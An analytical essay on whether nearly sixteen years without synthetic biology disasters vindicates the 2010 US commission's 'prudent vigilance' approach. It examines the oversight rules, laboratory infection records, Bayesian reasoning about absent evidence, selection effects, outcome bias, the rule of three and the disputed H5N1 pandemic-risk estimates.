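# What the absence of synthetic biology disasters shows about light-touch oversight

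## The 2010 decision and the record since

Synthetic biology is a field of biotechnology in which researchers design organisms, or parts of organisms, and build them with DNA that machines have made from chemicals. In December 2010 a US presidential commission advised against new regulation of the field, preferring to rely on existing rules and monitor developments. Almost sixteen years later, no major disaster has been generally accepted as caused by an engineered organism. Whether we can judge the commission's advice by that record depends on what the commission decided, which rules were in force, and what has gone wrong since.

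### What synthetic biology adds to genetic engineering

DNA is the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions. It contains four chemical building blocks called bases, written as A, C, G and T. The bases join in pairs, like the rungs of a ladder, so biologists measure the length of DNA in base pairs. A gene is a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and an organism's genome is all of its DNA.

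Genetic engineering began in the 1970s with cutting and pasting DNA. In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg spliced DNA from a bacterial virus into the DNA of a monkey virus. Biologists call the result recombinant DNA, and by the end of the decade they were using it to make human insulin. But they needed the source organism before they could cut a gene out of it. Chemical synthesis removes much of that constraint, because public databases hold the sequences of many genomes and a customer can order a gene from a company.

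*New Directions* (2010), by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, treated synthetic biology as one continuum of research. Most researchers in the field modify existing organisms. A University of California group, for instance, altered *E. coli* bacteria to produce a precursor of the malaria drug artemisinin. A smaller group of researchers hopes to build living systems from chemicals alone, which nobody had done as of 2010.

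### Venter's cell and the commission's advice

The commission's task arose from one experiment. On 20 May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, geneticist Craig Venter's research organisation, announced a bacterium that ran on a synthetic genome. The team started from the sequence of a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, and assembled its DNA from 1,078 pieces of about a thousand base pairs each. They joined these into 109 longer pieces, then 11, then a complete genome of just over a million base pairs, which they transplanted into a living cell of another species. The cell later lost its own genome and reproduced with the synthetic one. The commissioners took care to explain that this was not life from scratch, since the team had needed a living host and had synthesised a variant of an existing genome.

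*Synthia is Alive … and Breeding* (2010), by the Canadian technology watchdog ETC Group, called for a global moratorium on synthetic biology, and one of the group's campaigners compared the moment to the splitting of the atom. On the day of the announcement, President Obama asked his bioethics commission for a review.

The thirteen commissioners, led by the political scientist Amy Gutmann, reported on 16 December. They recommended prudent vigilance, which meant letting research continue while monitoring risks and reducing them as they appeared. This was a middle course between "unfettered freedom" for researchers and a moratorium until every risk had been identified and dealt with, both of which they rejected. They saw no need at that time for new agencies or new federal regulations.

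Their 18 recommendations also included White House coordination of the federal agencies, a search for gaps in how agencies assessed synthetic organisms before release into the environment, and compulsory ethics training for engineers who entered the field. If later reviews found serious unmanaged dangers, the government was to consider making some oversight mandatory for all researchers, whoever funded their work. Seven of the recommendations called for initial action within 18 months. Gutmann (2011), in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology*, complained that some commentators had misread the recommendations as calling for no restraint at all.

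The commission had two reasons for this advice. The first was a principle it called regulatory parsimony, which means imposing only as much oversight as justice, fairness, safety and security require. The commissioners worried that blunt legal limits could stop researchers from developing safeguards. The second was their judgement that knowing a virus's sequence was far from enough to make a working virus, and that few people had the money or skill to do it, although scientists had already rebuilt the poliovirus and the 1918 influenza virus.

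Fifty-eight organisations from 22 countries responded the same day in a letter to Gutmann, which ETC Group (2010) published. They objected that prudent vigilance had no precedent in law or policy and no agreed definition. They wanted the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a threat of harm before science has fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof. In practice, they asked for a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms, but not on laboratory research.

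Their fears were more varied than the word "disaster" suggests:

- Organisms would escape from commercial plants, and once out nobody could recall them.
- "Suicide genes", which engineers add so that an organism dies outside the laboratory, would fail, because evolution favours the mutants that have lost them.
- Amateurs would tip new life forms down the drain.
- Laboratory workers would fall ill without knowing what they had handled.
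- Plantations grown to feed synthetic microbes would take land and water in poorer countries.

After Venter's announcement, Friends of the Earth, an environmental campaign group, warned of organisms with "the potential to destroy ecosystems and threaten human health".

Some scientists and ethicists were also unhappy. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright told Wadman, in *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*, that the report was "very thin gruel". He wanted compulsory local review of all synthetic biology, and national review of the most worrying work, such as the production of pathogens (organisms that cause disease). Greg Kaebnick of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, liked the idea of continuing review but thought the commissioners were too relaxed about immediate dangers. Venter (2010), in *Statement from J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, called the recommendations "wise,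 warranted and restrained". Darnovsky (2010), in *Bioethics Commission on Synthetic Biology*, noted that the *Washington Post* reported that the commission had urged caution, while the *New York Times* reported that it had given a green light. The campaigners continued their efforts, and in March 2012 a coalition of 111 organisations issued its own principles for oversight, according to Common Dreams' *New Declaration Calls for Precautionary Oversight* (2012).

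Few of these claims were forecasts that later events could refute. The signatories of the 2010 letter were confident that synthetic organisms would escape, but they were vague about the consequences. They wrote of threats and potential harms without saying when these would occur, how often, or on what scale. A period without disasters is therefore weaker evidence against them than it might seem. The commissioners had been just as careful, calling the risks limited and tying their advice to the state of the field in 2010.

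### The rules in force in 2010

Regulators distinguish biosafety, which is protection against accidents with biological agents, from biosecurity, which is protection against theft and misuse. The United States had rules for both:

- **The NIH Guidelines.** The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first issued these safety standards for recombinant DNA work in 1976. They bind every institution that takes NIH money for such research. A local biosafety committee reviews each project and assigns it one of four biosafety levels, from 1 for the least dangerous work to 4 for the most. NIH expects institutions to report their own breaches.
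- **The select agent rules.** These are binding law for anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin. Laboratories must register and submit to inspection, the FBI vets the staff, and any theft, loss or release requires an immediate report. The rules also cover DNA that can produce a listed virus, though not the bare sequence information.
- **Voluntary screening of DNA orders.** In October 2010 the health department issued guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. It asked them to check their customers, and to compare orders of 200 base pairs or more with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. As the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) recounts, an industry consortium formed in 2009 had by then begun a screening scheme of its own.
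- **Ordinary product law.** Since 1986 federal policy has been to regulate a genetically engineered drug, food or pesticide under the same statutes as any other, according to the risks of the product and not the method of making it.

In 2010, light-touch oversight meant existing rules, voluntary standards and monitoring, without new licensing or binding limits made for the technology. Some binding rules still applied. Venter's team used private money for the synthetic genome, but had to follow the NIH Guidelines because the institute held federal grants for other work. The commission listed several gaps in coverage. Some federal rules did not cover privately funded research, and it was unclear whether the law on new microorganisms applied to amateurs with no commercial purpose. Federal agencies have since revised several of these rules, so oversight has not been the same throughout the years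 since 2010.

### What has and has not happened

A quiet record is a period in which nobody has publicly established a major harm. In synthetic biology, that harm would be a major incident, meaning an accident or attack with an engineered organism that causes mass casualties, an epidemic or lasting ecological damage. No official register of such incidents exists, so any statement about them covers only what has come to light by October 2026. The record differs considerably across four kinds of harm.

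**Accidental infection or epidemic.** No epidemic since 2010 has a generally accepted origin in an engineered organism that escaped from a laboratory, though the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a study covering 2000 to 2021 found 309 incidents of infection or escape, eight of them fatal. That count includes laboratory pathogens generally, so it shows that routes of escape exist but provides little evidence about engineered organisms in particular.

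At least one engineered organism, the live virus in the oral polio vaccine nOPV2, has started outbreaks. The vaccine's developers genetically altered the virus so that it would revert less often to a form that paralyses children. It still reverts occasionally, and since 2023 health agencies have traced some polio outbreaks in Africa to it. These outbreaks fall outside the definition of a major incident only because they began with a vaccination campaign, not an accident or an attack.

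**Deliberate attack.** No attack with an engineered organism since 2010 is publicly known. The episodes that the National Academies say made biosecurity central to US policy all happened earlier. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax bacteria but used a vaccine strain, and an American named Larry Wayne Harris bought plague bacteria by fraud. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores through the US mail, causing 22 cases of the disease and five deaths. None of these people needed genetic engineering. The public record may omit secret state programmes and foiled plots, since governments have reasons to keep quiet about both.

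**Ecological damage.** Nobody has publicly established lasting ecological damage from a product of synthetic biology either, but the absence of reports is weaker evidence here than it is for epidemics. Epidemics fill hospitals, but nobody would notice one microbe slowly displacing another in a river bed unless they were sampling the river. The ecologist Allison Snow had told the commission that predicting which new organisms might do irreversible harm would be extremely hard, and that an organism that looked feeble at first might evolve into a more successful one.

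The record does include harm to individuals. In December 2018 a 26-year-old laboratory worker in San Diego pricked her finger with a needle just after injecting a mouse with vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine. Whitehouse, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Novel Treatment of a Vaccinia Virus Infection from an Occupational Needlestick*, established that the virus was one of two genetically altered strains, though nobody could tell which. She developed a fever and dead tissue in the finger, which took 94 days to heal fully, and she stayed out of the laboratory for about four months. No doctor warned her until day 10 that she might infect others, though she infected nobody.

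In the other case, described in *Occupational HIV infection in a research laboratory with unknown mode of transmission* (Soria, Alteri and colleagues, 2016), a blood donor tested positive for HIV without any of the usual risk factors. The donor had spent the previous six months in a level-2 laboratory making virus particles that could not replicate. Genome sequencing matched the infection to an artificial hybrid of two HIV strains, which other researchers kept in the level-3 part of the same laboratory. Soria and colleagues presume that the hybrid reached the level-2 area through contamination or a wrong label. Nobody could recall an accident, and the infection was discovered only because the worker gave blood. The paper gives no year for the infection, so it may slightly predate 2010.

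Both viruses came from fairly routine genetic engineering, and neither resembles the novel life forms that the campaigners had in mind. But they infected people, and the existing rules did not prevent it.

### Counting accidents

Cases like these are laboratory-acquired infections, which people catch through work in a laboratory. A student might, for example, pick up *Salmonella* from a culture dish in a practical class. Most are this ordinary. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) found nine incidents that led to infection in Canada, where laboratories must report them. *Salmonella* and *E. coli* accounted for six of the nine.

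Whether nine is a large number depends on exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced the harm. A motorist with no accidents in ten years may be a careful driver or may have left the car in the garage, and the distance driven shows which. Exposure in laboratories is usually measured in lab-years. A lab-year is one laboratory doing the work in question for one year, so ten laboratories doing it for three years make thirty lab-years.

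A base rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, before anything is known about the particular case. If an airline loses one in every two hundred suitcases, a passenger's sensible first guess is that hers has a one in two hundred chance of being lost. She might revise that guess if she learns that her connection is tight.

Infection rates calculated from real figures can be unreliable. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the United States had 1,362 level-3 laboratories in 2008, and its authorities received reports of 11 laboratory-acquired infections from 2004 to 2010, none of them fatal and none passed on. If the number of laboratories stayed constant, those seven years would amount to about 9,500 lab-years, or one infection per roughly 870 lab-years. But the infection reports concern select agents, and the laboratories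 that hold select agents are not the same set as the level-3 laboratories, so the two counts don't quite match. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* cites an older survey, from 1976, with 4,079 infections and at least 173 deaths, and notes that the surveys it covers gave no denominator for calculating a worker's risk.

There have been no major incidents with engineered organisms, or almost none under a strict count that includes the polio vaccine. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many laboratories, companies and amateurs could have caused one, and for how long. Some of them worked under binding rules, some under voluntary ones, and some under hardly any. Does their record since 2010 show that the oversight worked?

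## The argument from a quiet record, premise by premise

Biologists were drawing conclusions from quiet records long before 2010. Paul Berg spliced together the DNA of two viruses in 1972. In July 1974, he and other American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments. They feared that a harmless microbe might become dangerous if it received genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer. Scientists everywhere observed the halt. In February 1975, researchers from many countries met lawyers, journalists and officials at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided, over the objections of some prominent participants, that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines. NIH issued its own guidelines in 1976.

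Twenty years after the conference, Berg and the biochemist Maxine Singer, who had also been there, wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had since done millions of experiments "without incident". Berg reused much of that article for the thirtieth anniversary in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), where he put the number at hundreds of millions. Neither article gives a source for its figure. According to both, nobody had documented any hazard to public health from the technology.

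In his 2004 article, Berg credits the conference with "identifying, evaluating and ultimately mitigating the perceived risks" of recombinant DNA. But he also writes that the overwhelming assessment today is that the scientists who insisted in the 1970s that there was no risk at all were right, which would mean the guidelines had no risk to mitigate.

Berg might have replied that he wrote "perceived" risks. By his account, the conference won the public's trust and the scientists avoided restrictive legislation. That may well be true, but those are political outcomes, and they give no reason to think that the guidelines prevented any infections.

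Hundreds of millions of uneventful experiments are compatible with three different lessons for other technologies. If Asilomar averted accidents, the next alarming technology needs a pause and strict rules, but if the sceptics were right, governments might do better to ignore the alarm. Berg and Singer recommended guidelines that change as knowledge accumulates. The early NIH rules banned some experiments and required rigorous containment for others, but by 1995 most recombinant DNA work was unregulated and good high schools taught it.

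### Five premises

The record of synthetic biology since 2010 is ambiguous in the same way. "Nothing terrible has happened, so the oversight worked" sounds like a single step, but it can rely on as many as five premises:

1. No major incident has happened.
2. If one had happened, we would know.
3. Under ineffective oversight, one would probably have happened.
4. The oversight, and nothing else, made the difference.
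5. The conditions that held then still hold.

Premise 1 holds as far as is publicly known, unless the nOPV2 polio outbreaks count. Premise 2 is more likely to hold for epidemics than for ecological damage.

Premise 3 requires that bad oversight would probably have led to a disaster, because enough laboratories, companies and malicious people were in a position to cause one. Premise 4 is a claim about why there has been no disaster, and there are many other possible explanations. Dangerous viruses may be hard to build, or hardly anyone may want to release one. Laboratory workers may take care for their own sake, whatever the rules are, or everyone may have been lucky.

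Premise 5 extends the conclusion from the past to the present, but the commissioners based their advice on the state of the field in 2010.

### Two kinds of success

People who say that oversight worked may mean that it prevented harm (preventive success), or that it was as strict as the danger warranted, whether or not it prevented anything (proportionate success).

Suppose a museum displays a granite boulder beside a sign asking visitors not to touch it, and after ten years the boulder is undamaged. The sign prevented nothing, because hands do not hurt granite, but the museum was still right not to hire a guard. Its decision was a proportionate success, though not a preventive one. A guard might have stopped one visitor with a spray can in that time, which would have been a preventive success but a disproportionate one, because his wages would have far exceeded the cost of cleaning the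 stone.

The two kinds of success need different premises, and so does the further conclusion that the same oversight will do in future:

| Premise | Preventive success | Proportionate success | Same oversight in future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No major incident happened | Needed | Needed, as evidence that the danger was small | Needed |
| 2. We would know if one had | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 3. Ineffective oversight would probably have led to one | Needed | Not needed | Only if the case rests on prevention |
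| 4. The oversight, and nothing else, made the difference | Needed | Not needed | Only if the case rests on prevention |
| 5. The same conditions still hold | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The museum can admit that the boulder would have survived without the sign. For the same reason, a defender of proportionate oversight can give up premises 3 and 4 without losing anything. But the defender does need an estimate of how large the danger was, which is not among the premises. The absence of disasters is some evidence that the danger was small, but it is no evidence that the oversight was lenient enough, since a boulder surrounded by guards would also be undamaged.

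The commission argued for proportionate oversight, under its principle of regulatory parsimony. A defender who also claims that this oversight prevented a disaster must argue that one was probable without it. That implies synthetic biology was very dangerous, which makes it hard to see why the screening of DNA orders should have been voluntary. The quiet record is also a problem for the critics, because the more dangerous they think the field is, and the weaker they think the rules are, the more surprised they should be by almost sixteen years without a disaster.

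### When silence is evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form it reads:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A smoke alarm with a good battery almost always sounds in a fire, so its silence is strong evidence that the house is not burning. An alarm with a flat battery is silent whether or not there is a fire, so the ratio is 1 and the silence doesn't change the odds of a fire.

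Suppose we start by thinking that oversight of synthetic biology is equally likely to have been effective or ineffective. The evidence is that no major incident has come to light. The probabilities that follow are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that disasters are rare whatever governments do. The probability of a record without disasters might then be 0.98 under effective oversight and 0.90 under ineffective oversight. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, so even odds that oversight is effective become 1.09 to 1, a probability of about 52%. Among 200 countries, half of them with effective oversight, 98 with effective oversight and 90 with ineffective oversight would have no disasters. Knowing that a country has had no disasters therefore barely helps in judging whether its oversight is effective.

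Now suppose that ineffective oversight nearly guarantees a disaster, with only a 0.05 probability of a quiet record. The ratio is then 19.6, and the probability that oversight is effective rises from 50% to about 95%. Of the 103 countries with quiet records, 98 have effective oversight.

The two cases have the same record and differ only in premise 3, the assumption about what happens when oversight fails. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same quiet years and still disagree about whether the oversight worked, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology was. Their starting beliefs about the oversight matter too. A critic who gave it a one in ten chance of being effective should end up at about 11% if the figure in premise 3 is 0.90, and at about 69% if it is 0.05.

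If disasters are rare, a disaster would be much stronger evidence about oversight than the absence of one. For example, if the probability of a disaster is 0.02 under effective oversight and 0.10 under ineffective oversight, a disaster would cut belief that oversight is effective from 50% to about 17%. The absence of a disaster would raise it by only about two percentage points.

If a disaster would lower our confidence in the oversight, the lack of one must raise it, if only slightly, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false when taken literally. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher Elliott Sober charitably reads the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. That reading fits the example in which disasters are rare, but not the one in which bad oversight almost always ends in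 disaster.

The figures so far assume premise 2, that every disaster becomes known. Suppose people would recognise only half of all disasters for what they were. In the dangerous case, the probability of a quiet record under ineffective oversight is then 0.05 plus half of 0.95, or 0.525. Under effective oversight it is 0.99. The earlier 95% therefore falls to about 65%.

Bayes' rule also shows why a count of experiments could not decide between Berg's two verdicts. A record without disasters was very probable, say 0.98, if recombinant DNA was dangerous and the guidelines contained the danger, and certain if it was never dangerous. The record therefore favours the view that there was no risk, but only slightly, and a billion more experiments without a disaster would not help much if both explanations made them nearly certain. Biologists had better evidence from elsewhere. Some people had feared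 that moving DNA between species would breach a natural barrier and disturb evolution, and Berg writes that this worry largely disappeared once researchers found that such exchanges occur in nature.

Premise 4 has the same problem in synthetic biology. If viruses are simply hard to build, a record without disasters is about as likely as it would be if the rules had stopped people from building them. Waiting longer will not distinguish between these explanations, but comparing places or periods with stricter and lighter rules might.

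### Nets and firing squads

Sometimes a likelihood ratio is 1 because of how the evidence reaches us. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. In an example that Sober discusses, somebody fishes with a net whose holes are too wide to hold small fish. Every fish in the catch is large, but this is no evidence that the water lacks small ones, because the net would have let them through. Secret state programmes may present the same problem. If governments would conceal any accident in these programmes, the lack of public reports is no evidence that such accidents are rare.

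Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, changes the fishing story by supposing that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond. The wide holes would then be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. By the same reasoning, a reporting scheme that leaves out some kind of accident is reassuring only if its designers had good grounds for thinking that kind harmless.

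Another selection effect comes from the choice of example. Thomas describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because no living centenarian has had one. A survey of lightly regulated technologies could have a similar flaw. Berg and Singer remarked that regulation of environmental hazards sometimes comes only after dramatic harm. A technology that causes a disaster under light rules is therefore liable to get stricter ones and drop out of the survey. The technologies that remain will make light-touch oversight look safer than it is. Synthetic biology's record is still evidence about synthetic biology, but the field is not a fair sample of lightly regulated technologies if it was picked because its record was quiet.

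Selection effects can also seem to apply where they do not. Sober once held that a prisoner who survives a firing squad cannot infer that the marksmen meant to miss, because he could never have observed his own death. Jonathan Weisberg objected in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that this ruled out plainly correct inferences, and that Sober had confused background knowledge with evidence. The prisoner learns something new when he finds himself alive, and his survival is much more likely if the marksmen intended to spare him. Sober later accepted the objection for the prisoner's case.

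The same puzzle arises for the whole human race. Nobody can discover in their own past a catastrophe that killed everybody. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records therefore lead us to underestimate threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, *P* is the probability that a catastrophe happened during some past period, and *Q* is the probability that humanity would survive it. Anyone looking back must belong to a history with survivors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a catastrophe in such a history is

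*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Dividing *P* by this gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

*η* = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*.

If a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it, *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. A catastrophe then occurs in about 9% of the histories that have survivors. The true probability is 5.5 times as high, so *η* is 5.5.

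This effect has very little to do with the record of synthetic biology, because nearly all major incidents would leave billions of people alive to notice. When humanity is certain to survive, *Q* is 1, *η* is 1 and there is no bias. Even if one major incident in a hundred would cause human extinction, *η* would be only about 1.005 with *P* at 0.5, so we would underestimate the probability of an incident by about half a per cent. Ćirković and colleagues restrict the effect to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, and they concentrate on natural ones. So nobody can dismiss the absence of ordinary epidemics from engineered organisms by saying that we would not be here to see them.

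That leaves the extreme case of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. Ćirković and colleagues argue that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events certain to wipe out humanity. Thomas disagrees, and I think his argument is better.

 

Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on a planet where an eruption may precede each generation and each eruption may end all life. Jack checks the geological record to see how often eruptions have happened. The long survival of life is evidence that eruptions are rare, but given that life has survived, the true rate is probably higher than the recorded one. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel out, so Jack should trust the observed frequency as he would trust a long run of coin tosses. A Martian with the same data, but in no danger from the eruptions, should reach the same estimate. The argument requires a long record, though, and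 sixteen years without human extinction is a very short one.

### A good outcome and a good decision

Even proof that the oversight had been effective would not show that the commission decided well in December 2010, because a poor decision can turn out well by luck.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania a list of medical decisions to judge. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decided to operate. The students were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating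 was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

The doctor had faced the same odds in both versions, and the students knew those odds. Baron and Hershey call the difference in ratings outcome bias. Each student judged both versions of each case, some distance apart on the questionnaire. In 44% of the pairs, the student gave the higher rating to the version that ended well, and in 9% to the version that ended badly. The rest were ties, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The sample was only 20 students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the effect again in a pre-registered replication with 692 people.

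If an engineered virus had escaped and killed thousands of people in 2015, many critics would have called the commissioners reckless, even though their report would have been identical. The commissioners should get no more credit for a quiet decade than they would have deserved blame for bad luck. Baron and Hershey also remark that we do not usually hold inquiries into policies that turn out well, so we may never properly examine a lucky decision.

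Outcomes can legitimately help in judging a decision, for instance as a clue to what the decision-maker knew when there is no better evidence. They help little here, because the commission published its reasons. Anyone can ask whether it was sensible in 2010 to believe that few people could build a virus from its sequence, or whether the gaps in the rules for private laboratories and amateurs warranted more urgency.

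Outcomes can also improve later decisions of a similar kind. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing from a deck with an unknown proportion of red cards, where each draw is informative about the next. The quiet years since 2010 are useful in this way, provided that conditions have not changed, which is premise 5. Berg recognized that conditions can differ. He doubted that another Asilomar could resolve the disputes over embryonic stem cells, because those involved economic interests and religious conflicts that had not troubled the scientists of 1975. Even if the deck stays the same, a run of black cards is weak evidence that it contains no red ones if the draws are few and red cards are rare.

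## What zero events can rule out when disasters are rare

Years without a disaster can rule out a high rate of disasters, just as a run of black cards can rule out a deck with many red ones. The lowest rate they can rule out depends on the exposure. For synthetic biology, we can use this calculation to test premise 3, the claim that ineffective oversight would probably have led to a major incident.

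### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability of drawing a red card, with each card returned and the deck reshuffled before the next draw. The chance of a black card is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* black cards in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If half the cards were red, ten black cards in a row would occur about once in a thousand attempts, so seeing them would be strong evidence against such a deck. If 1% were red, the same result would occur about 90% of the time.

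To set an upper limit on *p*, statisticians look for the value at which an unbroken run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, 3/*n* is an upper limit on its probability with 95% confidence, because at any higher probability the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) is the usual source.

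*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* revisits an example from that article. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years to make scans clearer causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction, but this doesn't show that the new agent is safer. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. Even on the old agent, there was a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would have a reaction.

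The limit is not an estimate of the new agent's risk, and it does not mean there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 1.8%. To work out either, we need to include what we believed about the risk before the first patient.

### When the prior does most of the work

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of the risk is thought to be before any data arrive. When there are many events, two people with different priors usually reach similar estimates. Winkler and colleagues show that this fails when there are no events.

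The standard priors for people who claim to know nothing about a risk are equivalent to having already seen some imaginary patients. One prior treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is equivalent to two imaginary patients, one of whom had a reaction. After 167 real patients without a reaction, it gives an estimated risk of 1 in 169, or 0.59%. Another is equivalent to one imaginary patient and half a reaction, and it gives 0.30%. The choice of prior matters this much because the only reactions counted are imaginary. If 50 of the 167 patients had reacted, both priors would have given about 30%.

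Both priors are also rather silly for a contrast agent, since they treat a risk above 50% as no less likely than a risk below it. Winkler and colleagues suggest a prior based on experience with the old agent, with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is under 0.75%. With this prior, the estimated risk is 0.022%, more than 25 times lower than the 0.59% estimated above from the same patients.

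Planning around the upper limit avoids the argument over priors, but it can understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the rate of false alarms. A higher rate of false alarms makes a positive result less worrying, so using the upper limit gave Casey only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Using a prior that drew on expert advice, Smith and his co-authors estimated about 5%.

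Few people could honestly write down a complete prior for laboratory accidents. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same difficulty, and some use conservative Bayesian inference to deal with it. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as being 90% sure that a system meets its design target. She then calculates the least favourable result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

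Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that under this method, no amount of failure-free testing can justify confidence in a failure rate below the design target. The assessor's stated belief is consistent with a system that only just meets the target, and it gives no reason to expect anything better. Salako and Muhammad (2025) similarly found in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that each success raises the worst-case probability that the software will keep working, but only towards a ceiling set by the assessor's initial beliefs.

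These results assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped that assumption and found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, a long enough run of successes will eventually lower it. For example, a machine whose failures come in bursts might work perfectly for years and then break down every day for a month. During a long clean run, a machine with rare, scattered failures would probably have failed at least once, whereas the bursty machine can easily run that long between bursts, so a longer clean run gives more reason to suspect bursts.

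Lab-years are not independent either. A laboratory keeps many of the same people, habits and air filters from year to year, so fifteen years without a disaster in one laboratory may be weaker evidence than one such year in each of fifteen laboratories.

### The argument over engineered flu

The best-documented attempt to estimate the probability of disaster from accident records concerns bird flu. The H5N1 virus has killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it. Most caught it from handling poultry, and it rarely spreads between people. In 2012 two teams published experiments that made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other. Fouchier had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In 2014 the US government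 paused new funding for such experiments on flu and two coronaviruses.

Infections, escapes and pandemics are easy to confuse. An infection means a laboratory worker catches the virus. An escape means the virus gets out into the community, typically because nobody noticed or reported the infection. A pandemic means the virus then spreads around the world. Most infections do not lead to an escape, and an escaped virus may die out after a few cases or none.

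Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories with select agents (the pathogens and toxins on the government's list) reported four infections at biosafety level 3. An average of 292 laboratories a year held such agents, for a total of 2,044 lab-years. The infection rate was about 0.2% per lab-year, which was a minimum because the total also included laboratories at levels 2 and 4. In models of flu outbreaks, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of setting off global spread. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per lab-year that the work causes a pandemic.

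Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied the probability of a pandemic by the number of deaths it could cause. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the new virus might kill 1% to 60% of those it infected. The original article estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Their *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected this to between 20 million and 1.6 billion, or an average of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per lab-year. The erratum did not change the probability of a pandemic.

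In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports and reached a very different answer for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be less than one in 70,000 worker-years. He then allowed for the precautions in Rotterdam:

| Step | Adjustment | Infections per worker-year, at most |
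|---|---|---|
| No viral infections in 70,000 worker-years | None | 14 in a million |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | Divide by 10 | 1.4 in a million |
| Vaccination, about 65% effective | Multiply by 0.35 | 0.5 in a million |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure, about 80% effective | Multiply by 0.2 | 0.1 in a million |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years. For the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on, he used the same 5% to 60% range as his critics. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the hospital would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people. He estimated that an infected worker would pass the virus on less than once every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function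 Research*, a review of the ethics, quotes Daniel Rozell's remark that this is more than twice the known age of the universe.

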